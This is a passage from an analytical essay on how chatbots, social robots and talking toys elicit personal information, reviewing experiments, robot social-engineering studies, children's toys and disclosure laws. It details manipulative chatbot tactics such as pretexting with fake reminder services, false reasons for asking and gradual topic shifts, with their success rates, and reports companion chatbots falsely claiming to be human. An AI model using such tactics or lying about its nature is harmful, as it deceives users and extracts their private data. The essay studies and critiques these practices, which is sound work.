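The paper also compares the 6 per cent of people who completed the whole form with the 84 and 88 per cent of questions that people answered in the two chatbot groups. These figures measure different things. Someone who filled in thirteen of the form's fifteen boxes would not be counted in the 6 per cent, but someone who answered thirteen of a chatbot's fifteen questions would have a response rate of 87 per cent.

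All three people who completed the form gave false information, as did one of the nine who completed part of it. An optional form with a vague promise of personalisation may simply be a bad way to ask for personal information.

HopeBot's results are consistent with this, since people who had already agreed to answer told it little more than they told a form. A chatbot's main advantage may therefore be that it gets people to start answering, and then to add information that a form would have no field for. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or a form with the same questions and the same skip button.

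### Where "12.5 times" comes from

Many people will know this experiment from the claim that people may give a malicious chatbot "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The claim comes from King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), which does not show the calculation. The number appears in neither the text of the paper nor the slides that the researchers presented at the USENIX Security conference that month.

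The words "up to" suggest that the ratio is the average for the most successful malicious chatbot divided by the average for a benign one. If so, a small change in the benign average would change the ratio a lot, because the benign chatbots collected almost nothing. For example, if they collected 0.4 details per person and the most successful malicious chatbot collected 5, the ratio would be 12.5. If they collected 0.8 instead, the ratio would fall to 6.25, even though the malicious chatbot still collected 5.

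Ordinary chatbots also seem to collect more personal information outside the laboratory. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of real ChatGPT conversations in which users who wanted help with something volunteered medical records and payslips. Paid volunteers with no particular problem have less reason to share such information, so the benign chatbots' total was probably lower than it would be in ordinary use, which would inflate any ratio based on it.

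The press release also calls the reciprocal chatbots "the most effective" and leaves out that the other two malicious kinds collected more. Euronews (2025) reported that people were more likely to share personal information with chatbots that first used empathy or emotional support, which is true only in comparison with the benign chatbots. Even *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a summary from the researchers' own HASP Lab written with help from ChatGPT, praises the social tactics without mentioning how well blunt questions worked.

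In their conference slides, Zhan and colleagues justify calling the reciprocal chatbot effective by pointing to its lower rate of false data and the higher trust people placed in it. That is a reasonable meaning of "effective" for a fraudster, who needs true answers from people who don't become suspicious. But most readers would take it to mean that kindness gets people to reveal the most, which is a different claim.

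### Going after one particular fact

A chatbot might collect many facts about Maria, such as her hobbies, without learning whether she is in debt, which is what a lender wants to know. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that helped with a task while secretly trying to obtain one chosen kind of information.

The participants were 84 people in China, recruited through WeChat groups. Their average age was 24, and most had studied engineering, technology or mathematics. Each held nine conversations about study, work or everyday life. Every version of the chatbot, including the comparison version, had a hidden aim and reworded its messages to avoid suspicion. The comparison version used no other tactic. Others led gradually from a harmless subject to a sensitive one, made a false guess that the user would want to correct, mentioned what other people do, or gave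 a false reason for asking. Two more versions mixed these tactics, one at random and one by adapting to the user.

This design avoids the main weakness of Zhan and colleagues' benign chatbot. The comparison version was also designed to collect the information, so any difference should come from the tactics rather than from simply asking.

In the main result, 61.7 per cent of conversations with tactics produced the targeted kind of information, compared with 20.2 per cent of those without. The tactics roughly tripled the success rate, a relative increase given in the paper's abstract as 205.4 per cent.

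The paper gives a rate of 32.7 per cent for the comparison version and uses it to calculate how much each tactic added.

| Version | Conversations that produced the targeted kind of information | Rise over 32.7 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Mix adapted to the user | 73.3% | 124% |
| False reason for asking | 63.3% | 94% |
| Random mix | 56.8% | 74% |
| Mention of what others do | 53.5% | 64% |
| Gradual change of subject | 49.5% | 51% |
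| False guess | 46.2% | 41% |

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why they have two baselines. The six rates in the table average 57.1 per cent, not 61.7, so the two sets of figures evidently come from different calculations, perhaps because one averages over conversations and the other over people or kinds of information. The paper also gives an average of 0.31 targeted facts per conversation that mentioned what others do, but the average must be at least 0.535 if 53.5 per cent of those conversations produced at least one such fact.

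With the higher baseline, the average rise is about 75 per cent, which is still large but much less striking than 205 per cent. The groups were also small. Seven versions of the chatbot and two kinds of aim make fourteen groups, with six people in each if they were equal. The most forthcoming participants disclosed about eight times as much as the least forthcoming, so one or two talkative people could noticeably change a group's average. The experiment supports the conclusion that tactics help a chatbot obtain a chosen kind of fact, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much they help.

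The results by type of information are more revealing. In a separate condition, the chatbots used the same tactics but had no particular target.

| Kind of information | Obtained when the chatbot was after it | Obtained when the chatbot had no target |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle and behaviour | 98% | 89% |
| Tracking, such as location | 66% | 19% |
| Financial | 60% | 18% |
| Medical | 55% | 20% |
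| Social and economic | 53% | 42% |
| Authenticating, such as identity numbers | 44% | 0% |

People talked about their habits whether or not the chatbot was instructed to ask about them. Instructions to ask made the most difference for money, health, location and proof of identity, which people do not bring up while asking for help with an essay. Maria, for example, might never have mentioned her debt to a general chatbot, but one instructed to find out would have had a good chance of getting her to reveal it.

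In one conversation the researchers describe, a student wanted help managing time before exams. The chatbot gave some sensible advice, then offered to set up personalised reminders, for which it said it needed a phone number. The student gave one, but the reminder service did not exist. This is pretexting, which is clearly wrong on the false-pretences view. In another conversation, a user refused to give the chatbot a work password because company policy forbade it. The chatbot's excuse for asking was just as plausible, but the user already had a firm rule and did not have to decide whether to believe the excuse.

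### Whether anyone noticed

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their participants did not detect the manipulation and found the manipulative chatbot more trustworthy. The first claim goes beyond the evidence. The researchers measured usability, trust, effort and negative attitudes, and treated good ratings as a sign that nobody had noticed, but someone could suspect a chatbot's motives and still find it useful.

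The second claim depends on the condition. When the chatbot was not seeking a particular kind of information, people trusted the adaptive version more than the comparison version and were more satisfied with it. When it was, they rated the two about the same. Both versions were secretly designed to collect information, so the experiment does not show how either compares with an honest assistant. Still, neither result suggests that the tactics put people off, and Zhan and colleagues found something similar for their reciprocal chatbot.

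Participants' comments help explain why. One mistakenly thought the chatbot was asking for more information so that it could help better with the task. This misunderstanding is the wrong that the false-pretences view describes. Another said, "I feel hard to refuse the chatbot due to its enthusiastic appearance." That disclosure can be explained without a false belief, because the chatbot's enthusiasm made refusing feel rude, much as the view about exploited trust would predict.

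Users complained that the chatbot wandered off the subject, especially when it mixed tactics at random, and some thought the version that gave false reasons was robotic. A commercial developer could probably fix many of these faults by testing different versions on far more people than the study's 84.

### What the counts leave out

Both experiments count each item of personal information equally, whether it is a hobby or a diagnosis. A chatbot that learns someone's age, country and hobbies therefore scores three, while one that learns only that she has been thinking about suicide scores one. In Zhan and colleagues' study, people most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title, and less often their health conditions and income.

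Harmless items can also become revealing in combination. Zhan and colleagues had permission to publish the conversations but did not, because they could not properly anonymise them. Even without a name and address, the dates when a person graduated, was promoted and changed employer may be enough to find her online. A better measure of disclosure would record how intimate each item was as well as how many there were. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how people share information with personalised models over time, draws on research that classifies disclosures by breadth and depth.

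Most of the answers are unverified. Zhan and colleagues checked a small sample against basic demographic records. Zhang and colleagues did not check any, partly to protect anonymity, although participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information. Nobody knows how many of the medical and financial disclosures, which matter most, were true.

The participants were volunteers whom universities paid to talk to a chatbot. They may have trusted it because they trusted the researchers, in which case people would tell a stranger's chatbot less. They also had no urgent need for help, and someone frightened by a letter from the bank might say much more. Zhang and colleagues argue that their technically minded students were probably harder to fool than the general public. That is plausible, but the students may also have been more willing to cooperate with a study. It is hard to say whether,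 overall, these biases led participants to disclose more or less than people would outside a study.

The models are also old. Zhan and colleagues used Llama 3 and an early Mistral model, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write every reply. Zhang and colleagues also compared three models for planning the conversation and found no clear difference, but this is only weak evidence that a small model could both plan the conversation and write the replies. Newer models write more naturally, and the larger Llama model's success suggests this could make them better at drawing people out. They might also be more likely to refuse an operator's instruction to do so. Only new experiments could show which effect is larger.

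Neither study included any tracking, which is the most important gap when comparing chatbots with passive collection. Companies can often guess age, country, gender and hobbies from someone's browsing, so a chatbot that collects them may add little. But tracking would probably never reveal the honeymoon, the disapproving mother or the former husband's gambling. Researchers could test the difference by using a tracker and a chatbot on the same consenting people and checking both sets of conclusions against the truth. Until they do, the claim that elicitation reveals more than tracking rests on examples like Maria's rather than on measurement.

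### What people tell ordinary chatbots

Surveys and collections of real conversations avoid some of the problems of laboratory experiments. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people about what they share with chatbots in *AI is from the devil*. Users reported that they rarely disclosed personal identifiers or passwords but often talked about their lifestyle, health, standard of living and opinions. This partly matches the Chinese experiment, in which people readily talked about their habits but gave up authenticating details only when the chatbot sought them. The results differ on health, which survey respondents often discussed but the experiment's participants seldom mentioned unprompted, perhaps because a conversation about exams gave them no reason to bring up an illness.

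Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, collected 100,342 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, and used a language model to look for private data in them. A collection of this size can show what people mention when they have a real reason to use a chatbot. But people may avoid sharing their most embarrassing conversations, and the three products are general assistants, not chatbots built to extract secrets. Data from real use of chatbots like the shopping companion would have to come from the companies that run them, or from a regulator with the power to demand their records.

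### How memory changes what people say

Both main experiments were also short, while a companion may talk to someone every evening for months. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied what happens when an assistant remembers earlier conversations. Their assistant was not told to extract anything, so the study did not repeat Zhan and colleagues' experiment. It was closer to a test of the vicious cycle that Steeves and Kerr described in 2005, although no company was trying to start the cycle.

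Most of the users were simulated. A language model played 300 people, each with 24 personal attributes from American census data, and asked an assistant for help in 80 separate sessions. The assistant could consult summaries of earlier sessions in one condition but not in the other. The researchers kept the same kind of record in both conditions and measured how many attributes a model could correctly infer from it. By the later sessions, the model could infer more attributes when the assistant had used the summaries, and the gap generally widened.

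The cause was common in ordinary conversation. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts at work. The assistant stores this and, in a later session, gives advice that assumes the user works shifts. The user agrees and adds another detail, which the assistant also stores. If the user doesn't comment on the assumption, the assistant may store that too, even if it was only a guess.

In the opening message of a session, before the assistant had spoken, users were about equally likely to disclose exact facts whether or not the assistant had a memory. In later messages, they did so 18.5 per cent of the time when it had a memory and 12.1 per cent when it did not. More than a third of the replies from the assistant with a memory mentioned something from an earlier session. When the researchers removed these mentions, later disclosures fell by about twice as much as the effect of a single reply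 would have predicted, as one would expect if each disclosure helped to produce the next.

Simulated users could not easily protect themselves. Correcting a wrong guess about an attribute reveals the right answer. Refusing to discuss the attribute can also reveal it, because users with something sensitive to hide refused more often, and a refusal moved the model's next guess towards the sensitive answer. If Maria tells a companion that she would rather not talk about money, it may infer that she is in financial trouble. The freedom to refuse, which seemed to give her more control over a chatbot than over a tracker, therefore protects her less than it appears to.

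Real people may not react as a language model does when it plays a person. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot in which eight people used an assistant whose memory was sometimes on and sometimes off. The researchers had asked them not to state any of the attributes, but for all eight the record revealed more new attributes while the memory was on. Eight people are too few to say how large the effect is, but it does not seem to exist only in simulations.

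In this loop, the assistant learned more by making assumptions, whereas Steeves and Kerr worried about one that learned more by becoming a better friend. A companion could do both. Kaneko and colleagues reduced the problem with a short instruction telling the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes in its replies. The record then revealed about as little as it had without memory, and the assistant kept most of its helpfulness. Filtering what users wrote, or what the assistant stored, reduced its helpfulness much more.

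## Robots, toys and children

The chatbots in those experiments used only text. A robot can also look at someone, follow her along a corridor or appear to be in trouble, and a child can take a talking toy to bed. This could make elicitation by robots worse than by chatbots, but few experiments have tested whether people reveal more to a machine with a body.

### Boxie and honest charm

Boxie, a little MIT robot, was unobjectionable on the false-pretences view, since it told people its name and purpose and had a button for sending it away. But its charm was carefully planned. *Interactive Physical Agents for Story Gathering* (Reben, 2010) describes placing large eyes far apart and low on an oversized head to make the robot look young and naive. A white acrylic shell looked frightening, so Reben used cardboard. Boxie had a high, childish voice, hesitated at junctions as if lost, and squirmed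 when it got stuck. *A Mobile Interactive Robot for Gathering Structured Social Video* (Reben and Paradiso, 2011) says the robot was modelled on a lost and helpless child, whom people would instinctively want to help.

Reben tried two scripts. The first gave people instructions without saying what the robot was for, and they were wary of it. In the second, Boxie explained the film it was making, told jokes and praised people's answers. The share of people who completed the interview was 12 per cent with the first script and 48 per cent with the second, or about 3 and 12 people if the 50 encounters were split evenly. The second script changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the explanation helped. But Reben and Paradiso advise other designers to be open about a robot's purpose, because people distrust a machine that needs their help and doesn't say why. Openness was useful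 to Boxie because it had no secret that would have put people off.

The button was a limited safeguard because, once the interview began, pressing it made Boxie repeat the question. People could still put the robot down or walk away, and 70 per cent of the encounters ended early.

Boxie's helplessness was partly an act. It needed people to make its film, but it wasn't looking for its way when it hesitated at a junction. In Reben's survey of 25 people who had interacted with it, 80 per cent said they did so because it asked for help. Hardly any said they wanted to be in the film, which was the honest reason Boxie had given them for taking part. On Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence, Boxie is a borderline case, because its designer chose cuteness for its effect but also took care to tell people what they were agreeing to.

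Fewer than one in ten of these people felt that the robot was using them. Ten people who had refused to interact with the robot answered a separate survey, and most of them suspected it of an ulterior motive. Both surveys went to a mailing list at the laboratory that built the robot, where people were probably more relaxed about robots than most. Reben also wanted to keep people from feeling used, which a designer can do without treating them fairly.

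The best defence of Boxie is that it asked for little. It asked people for their names, what they did at the laboratory, anything else they cared to say, a dance and an e-mail address, and the film went where Boxie had said it would. Its successors, the BlabDroids, asked for much more. MIT Docubase reports that they spoke in the voice of a seven-year-old boy and asked people who they loved most and what the worst thing they had ever done to somebody was. Connecticut Public's *Sometimes We Feel More Comfortable Talking To A Robot* (2018) describes Reben's aim as seeing how much he could get people to reveal.

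In press coverage collected on Reben's page *BlabDroid*, he recalls a runner who met one of the robots at MIT after the Boston Marathon. An Icelandic volcano had stopped the man from flying home to Germany, and he was soon "spilling his guts". Reben thought he seemed to want someone to talk to. The robot may have done him good, but a stranded, lonely man is easier to charm than a student on a lunch break, and he has more to lose if what he says ends up in a film. It is harmless for a robot to charm people into giving their names, but charming them into revealing the worst thing they have done needs more justification.

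### Robot social engineering

Security researchers worry about robots that are less honest than Boxie. Postnikoff and Goldberg's short 2018 paper *Robot Social Engineering* connected two fields that had mostly been separate. Research on human-robot interaction had shown that robots can persuade people, and research on computer security had shown how criminals exploit persuasion. Postnikoff's 2020 master's thesis of the same name defines robot social engineering as robots' use of social abilities to manipulate people to achieve a goal. The goal need not be criminal, so the definition might include Boxie.

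Postnikoff identifies several risks that a robot's body adds. People treat a robot as an individual and rarely consider that someone else might have taken it over, so an intruder inherits the trust they have placed in it. People are also bad at guessing what a robot can sense. In one experiment she describes, most participants were surprised to learn that a robot could see behind itself without turning its head. A robot also needs cameras and microphones to hold a conversation, so it can hardly ask a question without recording the room. This makes elicitation and passive collection even harder to separate in a robot than in a chatbot.

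Some manufacturers increase the risk by promoting remote access. In TechTarget's *Robot social engineering works because people personify robots* (2018), Postnikoff said that companies like to advertise this feature, which lets an owner check through the robot's camera that the front door is locked, but an intruder can use it too. She had mentored computer science students who hacked into robots within hours of their first lesson on the subject. Even when a household robot's maker has good intentions, its owner cannot be sure who is listening through it.

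Buyers also have difficulty judging manufacturers' claims. Hartzog argues that people are easy to mislead because they get their ideas of what robots can do from films and books, and that they often trust a robot because its maker has a good reputation. American law requires companies to have evidence for their claims before advertising them, so a maker that called a robot a safe confidant would need evidence that the robot was secure enough to justify the description.

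### What people have told robots

*Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest of the experiments on robots that seek personal information. Sixty-one Italian adults each came to play a treasure hunt in a room with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Before the game, iCub unexpectedly made small talk for a few minutes, asking for the sort of facts that websites use to check someone's identity, such as birth dates and the names of relatives and pets. According to Aroyo's thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, 92 per cent of participants answered every question. They rated the questions 2.4 for intrusiveness on a scale where 7 meant very intrusive, and said they had answered honestly.

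Aroyo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people trust robots enough to disclose sensitive information. But iCub asked its questions before the treasure hunt, the part of the experiment designed to build trust. Participants had also signed a consent form at a research institute that promised to protect their data, so they may have been trusting the institute rather than the robot.

The study had no human interviewer to compare with the robot, iCub. Participants thought they would have told a person much the same, rating this 6.6 out of 7 on average. Only five said they felt more open with iCub because a machine could have no ulterior motives or prejudices. These five were mistaken about the situation, since an experimenter was timing the robot's lines and a camera and microphone were hidden in the room.

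*Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Ghent University and the security company Kaspersky. Five participants were told that they would be testing how well a Pepper robot spoke Dutch, then left alone with it. A hidden operator controlled what the robot said and obtained about one personal fact a minute, including dates of birth and first cars. Kaspersky's *Social exposure* (2019) makes the experiment seem much larger than it was. It reports that the method worked with "all but one participant" and gives the total number of participants as around 50, but that total covers three separate experiments. Success with four of five people shows that the method can work, but the sample is too small to show how often it would.

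Neither experiment shows that the robot's body mattered. In *Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot* (2015), a robot or a person gave 81 adults a tour and then asked them to keep one of the guide's failings secret. When an experimenter asked about it directly, 59 per cent of those who had met a highly sociable robot kept the secret, compared with 67 per cent of those who had a human guide and 11 per cent of those who had met the same robot with a more basic manner. This experiment measured loyalty rather than disclosure of personal information, but it suggests that manner matters more than having a body. The setting matters too. In *Evaluating People's Perception of Trust and Privacy based on Robots' Appearance*, a study of 54 people, participants relied heavily on context when they judged what a robot was for and how sensitive the information was.

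Lying was one defence people used against the blunter chatbots, and robots might eventually take it away. In another of Aroyo's experiments, iCub learned to tell when people were lying with 75 per cent accuracy. That is too unreliable to establish whether a particular answer is a lie, but a company could use it to decide which answers to ask about again.

### What people have let robots do

News reports often combine these results with experiments on whether people will open doors for robots or obey them, but the risks are different. Someone who chats about her first car may not realise that she has given anything away, and she is the one who may suffer for it, whereas people who hold a door open know they have done so, and the risk falls on everybody inside.

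In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues had a robot ask passers-by to let it into a locked student residence at Harvard. Sometimes the robot carried cookies and displayed the branding of a made-up delivery company. Wolfert and colleagues ran a similar experiment at a building in Ghent, where staff had strict instructions not to let anyone into the secured area.

| Experiment | Robot | Whom it asked | How often they let it in |
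|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | Plain | Individuals | 3 of 16 |
| Booth and colleagues | Plain | Groups | 10 of 14 |
| Booth and colleagues | With cookies | Individuals | 16 of 21 |
| Booth and colleagues | With cookies | Groups | 8 of 10 |
| Wolfert and colleagues | Plain | Staff | 40% of 20 encounters |
| Wolfert and colleagues | With pizza | Staff | All of about a dozen |

The cookie deliveries were a form of pretexting, and they made people on their own much more likely to let the Harvard robot in. Groups let it in readily with or without cookies, perhaps because nobody wanted to be the one to object. Robohub reports that only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access. Eight individuals said afterwards that they had thought it might be a bomb, and seven of them had helped it anyway.

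Booth told Harvard's engineering school that she feared "we trust robots too much". That may be right, but neither experiment included a person delivering pizza to the same door. People often hold doors for human couriers, and they may have done the same for the robot out of habit.

In experiments, robots have not always been more persuasive than people. Postnikoff describes a study by Derek Cormier and colleagues in which a small robot or a man told people to keep renaming computer files, a deliberately tedious task. The robot kept 46 per cent of its participants working for the full 80 minutes, while the man kept 86 per cent. But a robot can still influence people who would otherwise have been left alone. The University of Southampton's *The Robot made me do it* (2020) reports that people took more risks in a simulated gambling game when a robot encouraged them than when they had no encouragement.

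All 37 people who completed Aroyo's treasure hunt also took iCub's advice to stake their €7.50 prize on finding one more egg, which would double it. Only 16 found the egg, so the average return was about €6.50 and the advice was slightly bad. But the study had no group that faced the same choice without the robot's encouragement, and some people would surely have gambled anyway.

In the last of the Ghent experiments, four people did chores on a robot's instructions. All four put an unknown USB stick into a computer, and three opened a sealed envelope and showed the robot what was inside. Wolfert and colleagues warn that participants may have been obeying the researchers who had introduced the robot. The same doubt applies to most of these studies. Outside the lab, a customer may likewise answer the questions of a robot in a bank lobby because it has the bank's authority behind it.

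### Children's secrets

Hartzog writes that children who meet a remotely controlled robot that seems to act by itself will tell it secrets they would not tell their parents or teachers. The research he cites only partly supports this. In 2011, the computer scientist Cindy Bethel and her colleagues had children aged four to six play follow-the-leader with an adult and a humanoid robot. A researcher told each child a secret and asked the child not to share it. During breaks in the game, the adult and the robot each tried to draw the secret out with a series of prompts.

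The children were about as likely to tell the secret to the robot as to the adult, and needed about as much prompting. Wolfert and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that young children readily share secrets with robots, which is true, but they leave out that the children told the adult about as readily. The secret was also a stranger's, so the experiment does not show what a child would tell a robot about trouble at home.

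*Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots* (Kory Westlund and Breazeal, 2015) comes closer to Hartzog's claim. The short paper describes two incidents that arose during studies, one in which children told secrets to a robot and one in which children were deceived about who controlled the robot. These incidents show that the problem exists, but the paper does not count disclosures, so it does not show how common the problem is.

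A robot no more persuasive than an adult could still be a serious concern. Most children meet few adults whose job is to question them, and parents usually know who those adults are. A toy is available every day, can keep asking questions indefinitely, and can be controlled by a company the child has never heard of.

Children may also be especially responsive to Boxie's method. *Can You Help Me* (2026) found that children trusted a robot more when it asked them for help, and felt closer to it when it asked for help with its feelings than when it only stated them. A toy that says it is sad and asks what the child does when she is sad would use this effect and also draw out information about her. In *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, however, children noticed when a robot revealed private information, and whether they minded depended on their age and gender.

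### Toys that ask questions

Mattel and the start-up ToyTalk released Hello Barbie in November 2015. When a child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, the doll sent the recording over the internet to ToyTalk, whose software chose a reply from about 8,000 scripted lines. Hello Barbie asked about the child's family, interests and plans for the future, and could bring up some of the answers later. ELLEgirlBuddy's writers had used much the same technique on teenagers.

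ToyTalk kept the recordings and could use them to improve its speech recognition, but the companies promised not to use them for advertising. Parents had to consent before Hello Barbie would talk, and could listen to the recordings and delete them. Campaigners called for a boycott and security researchers found flaws in the system, but the FTC brought no case. By the standards of the false-pretences view, the companies were fairly honest, at least with parents. The child talking to the doll was less likely to understand that a company was receiving what they said.

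In December 2016, the Norwegian Consumer Council reported that anyone near the doll My Friend Cayla could connect to it by Bluetooth and talk or listen through it. The council also reported that the doll recited praise for Disney films. American consumer groups complained to the FTC that Cayla and its app asked children for their names, their parents' names, their school and where they lived. The doll's maker, Genesis Toys, sent children's speech to Nuance, an American speech-recognition company, and the terms allowed broad use of it.

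Germany's Federal Network Agency banned Cayla in February 2017 and told parents to destroy the doll, relying on a law against surveillance devices disguised as everyday objects. The law applied because strangers could listen through the doll's insecure microphone. It did not restrict what Cayla asked, so a secure doll that visibly recorded could have gone on asking children where they lived. In France, the data protection authority ordered Genesis to improve the toy's security and tell people what happened to their data. The FTC announced no action on the American complaint.

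The AI toys of 2025 and 2026 compose their own questions. In November 2025, the consumer group US PIRG published tests of several such toys. One, the robot Miko 3, told a tester that secrets were safe with it, although its maker's privacy policy allowed the company to share data with others. Campaigners accuse "therapy bots" of making much the same promise to adults. A small child cannot check such a promise and is unlikely to doubt it.

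A teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, discussed sexual fetishes and told testers where to find knives. In response, OpenAI cut off the bear's maker, FoloToy, which briefly withdrew the toy. In January 2026, security researchers found that another company, Bondu, had left more than 50,000 of its toys' conversations with children open to anyone with a Google account. The conversations included children's names, birth dates, and likes and dislikes. Bondu quickly fixed the flaw. That month, California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with built-in chatbots to minors.

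American regulators have also penalised toy makers, but mostly for collecting data unnoticed or failing to protect it. VTech paid $650,000 in 2018 after hackers accessed children's data that it had collected without proper consent. In 2025, the FTC accused Apitor, which sells programmable robots, of letting a Chinese company collect children's locations through its app. The authorities did not object to a toy's conversation in either case.

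### Parental consent and open conversation

Both of those American cases were brought under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services whose operators know a user is under 13. A company must explain to parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child. Parents can ask to see the information, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The FTC's rule under the Act defines collection to include "requesting, prompting, or encouraging" a child to submit information, as well as passive tracking, so it clearly covers elicitation. The rule also covers facts about the child's parents if the company combines them with information that identifies the child.

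Parental consent works reasonably well for a form because a parent can read it before deciding whether the child should fill it in, but nobody can read a conversation before it happens. Suppose a father agrees that a toy may record his daughter's voice "to provide personalised play". Six weeks later, the toy asks how her day was, and she says that he has been sleeping on the sofa since he lost his job. He could not have foreseen the question or her answer when he consented, and he may never find out about either.

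A company does not need a parent's consent to record a child's voice if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request and then deletes it immediately. The FTC adopted this exception as a policy in 2017 and has since written it into its children's privacy rule. The exception does not cover toys that ask for a child's name or toys that keep recordings to make later conversations more personal, and this personalization is what makes the new toys attractive.

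The rule also forbids a company to make a child disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity, a limit that looks more useful against prying. A racing game that demanded a child's address would plainly break it. But a talking toy's whole activity is conversation, so its maker can argue that almost any friendly question is necessary, as can a company that runs a companion chatbot for adults. The toy also doesn't have to demand an answer, since a child who likes it will usually give one.

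The FTC strengthened the rule in 2025. Companies now need separate consent to share children's data with others unless the sharing is integral to the service, and they may not keep the data indefinitely. The rule also now covers voiceprints. These changes limit what companies can do with the information a child gives, and would have mattered for Cayla and Bondu, but they do little to limit what a toy can ask.

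Consent from one family does not cover the other children who play with the toy. After Hello Barbie's release, parents in California sued over recordings of playmates whose own parents had not consented. A doll can't easily tell which child is speaking, and adding voice recognition would mean collecting yet more sensitive data.

Finally, COPPA assumes that a parent is the right person to protect a child's information, which is not always true. A girl who tells a doll that she hates her stepfather may mind her mother hearing it far more than a company storing it. Bethel and her colleagues were studying whether robots could help question children who might have been maltreated. Such a child may need to tell someone what has happened at home, but the parent with the legal right to hear the recording could be the person she fears.

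## Whether notices and warnings protect people

COPPA assumes that parents can protect a child once a company has told them what it collects. The false-pretences view assumes something similar about adults, because if deception is what makes it wrong to draw people out, an honest notice should put things right. Maria's shopping companion could show her four kinds of notice:

- From a machine notice, she would learn that she is talking to a program.
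- From a purpose notice, she would learn what the program is trying to find out about her, and why.
- From a destination notice, she would learn that lenders will receive her answers.
- From a manipulation label, she would learn that a particular message, such as the remark about an expensive month, is an attempt to get her to confide.

Maria never thought the companion was a person, so she would have learned nothing from a notice that it was a machine. Even so, lawmakers have focused on such notices.

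### What the law requires

| Law | In force since | When people must learn that they are talking to a machine | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | When a bot would otherwise deceive them to make a sale or win a vote | None in the section itself |
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
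| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person would think the chatbot human; always for known minors, with a reminder at least every three hours | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | From the start of the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

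California's bot law is the narrowest. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only if the person using the bot intends to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot used only to get Maria's secrets might fall outside it.

California's and New York's AI companion laws apply even without an intent to mislead, though California's does not cover chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does not require operators to notify adults whom the chatbot would not fool, whereas the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a section of New York's law, requires a notice for everyone. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* describes New York's law as the first of its kind in any state. Only New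 York's attorney general can enforce that law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, while Californians can sue under theirs.

Article 50 covers AI systems designed for genuine two-way exchange with people but not those that only collect data, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. It therefore applies to most elicitation. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly. In July 2026 an EU amending law, summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed other parts of the Act. Within Article 50, it delayed only the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market, until 2 December 2026.

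None of these rules makes an operator reveal what its chatbot is trying to learn. Article 50 comes closest. It requires whoever runs a robot or toy that reads people's emotions from their faces or voices to disclose that it does so, but the Commission says they need not explain why. European data protection law does require companies to state what they use personal data for and who receives it, but they usually do this in a privacy policy.

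### Chatbots that claimed to be human

Andelka Phillips's *The Ticker Tape* quotes the answers that seven companion chatbots gave in November 2026 when asked whether they were human. Five claimed to be human, while Pi and a chatbot on Nastia said they were not. Another chatbot on Nastia said it was "fully flesh and blood", and an Oscar Wilde chatbot on Character.ai said it was "quite human, I assure you". Another on Character.ai and one on Kindroid said they travelled through time. One on Nomi said it definitely thought it was human, but later said it could not say whether it was an AI.

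Some of this was role-play. People who start a chat with an Oscar Wilde chatbot don't expect to reach the real Wilde, and they may be annoyed if it keeps breaking character. The first Nastia chatbot is harder to excuse, because its answer could have come from any stranger on a dating app. Seven exchanges are too few to show how often companion chatbots say such things, but they show that several services allowed it.

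A chatbot can also contradict a notice. Character.ai has displayed a line on its chat screens saying that users are not talking to a real person, but a lonely user may prefer to believe a character that claims to be real. The laws in the table require operators to give notices but do not plainly forbid chatbots from denying them, although a sincere-sounding denial could fail the FTC's deception test. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would make bots answer truthfully when asked, according to BillTrack50, but it has been stuck in committee since August 2025.

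Four of the seven chatbots asked what had prompted the question. One was Pi, which had just admitted to being an AI and then said it was "here with you, fully present". A chatbot can therefore be honest about being an AI and still respond to a question about itself by asking about the user.

### How people react to a machine notice

People react to being told that they are talking to a machine, but not always by saying less. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as skilled staff did. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by nearly 80 per cent, and customers became curt.

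Those customers had little reason to confide in anyone. In the virtual-interviewer study, people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (2018), Ho, Hancock and Miner found that people benefited equally from sharing their feelings whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person. A notice that people are talking to a machine may therefore reassure those with a secret, even if it puts off customers.

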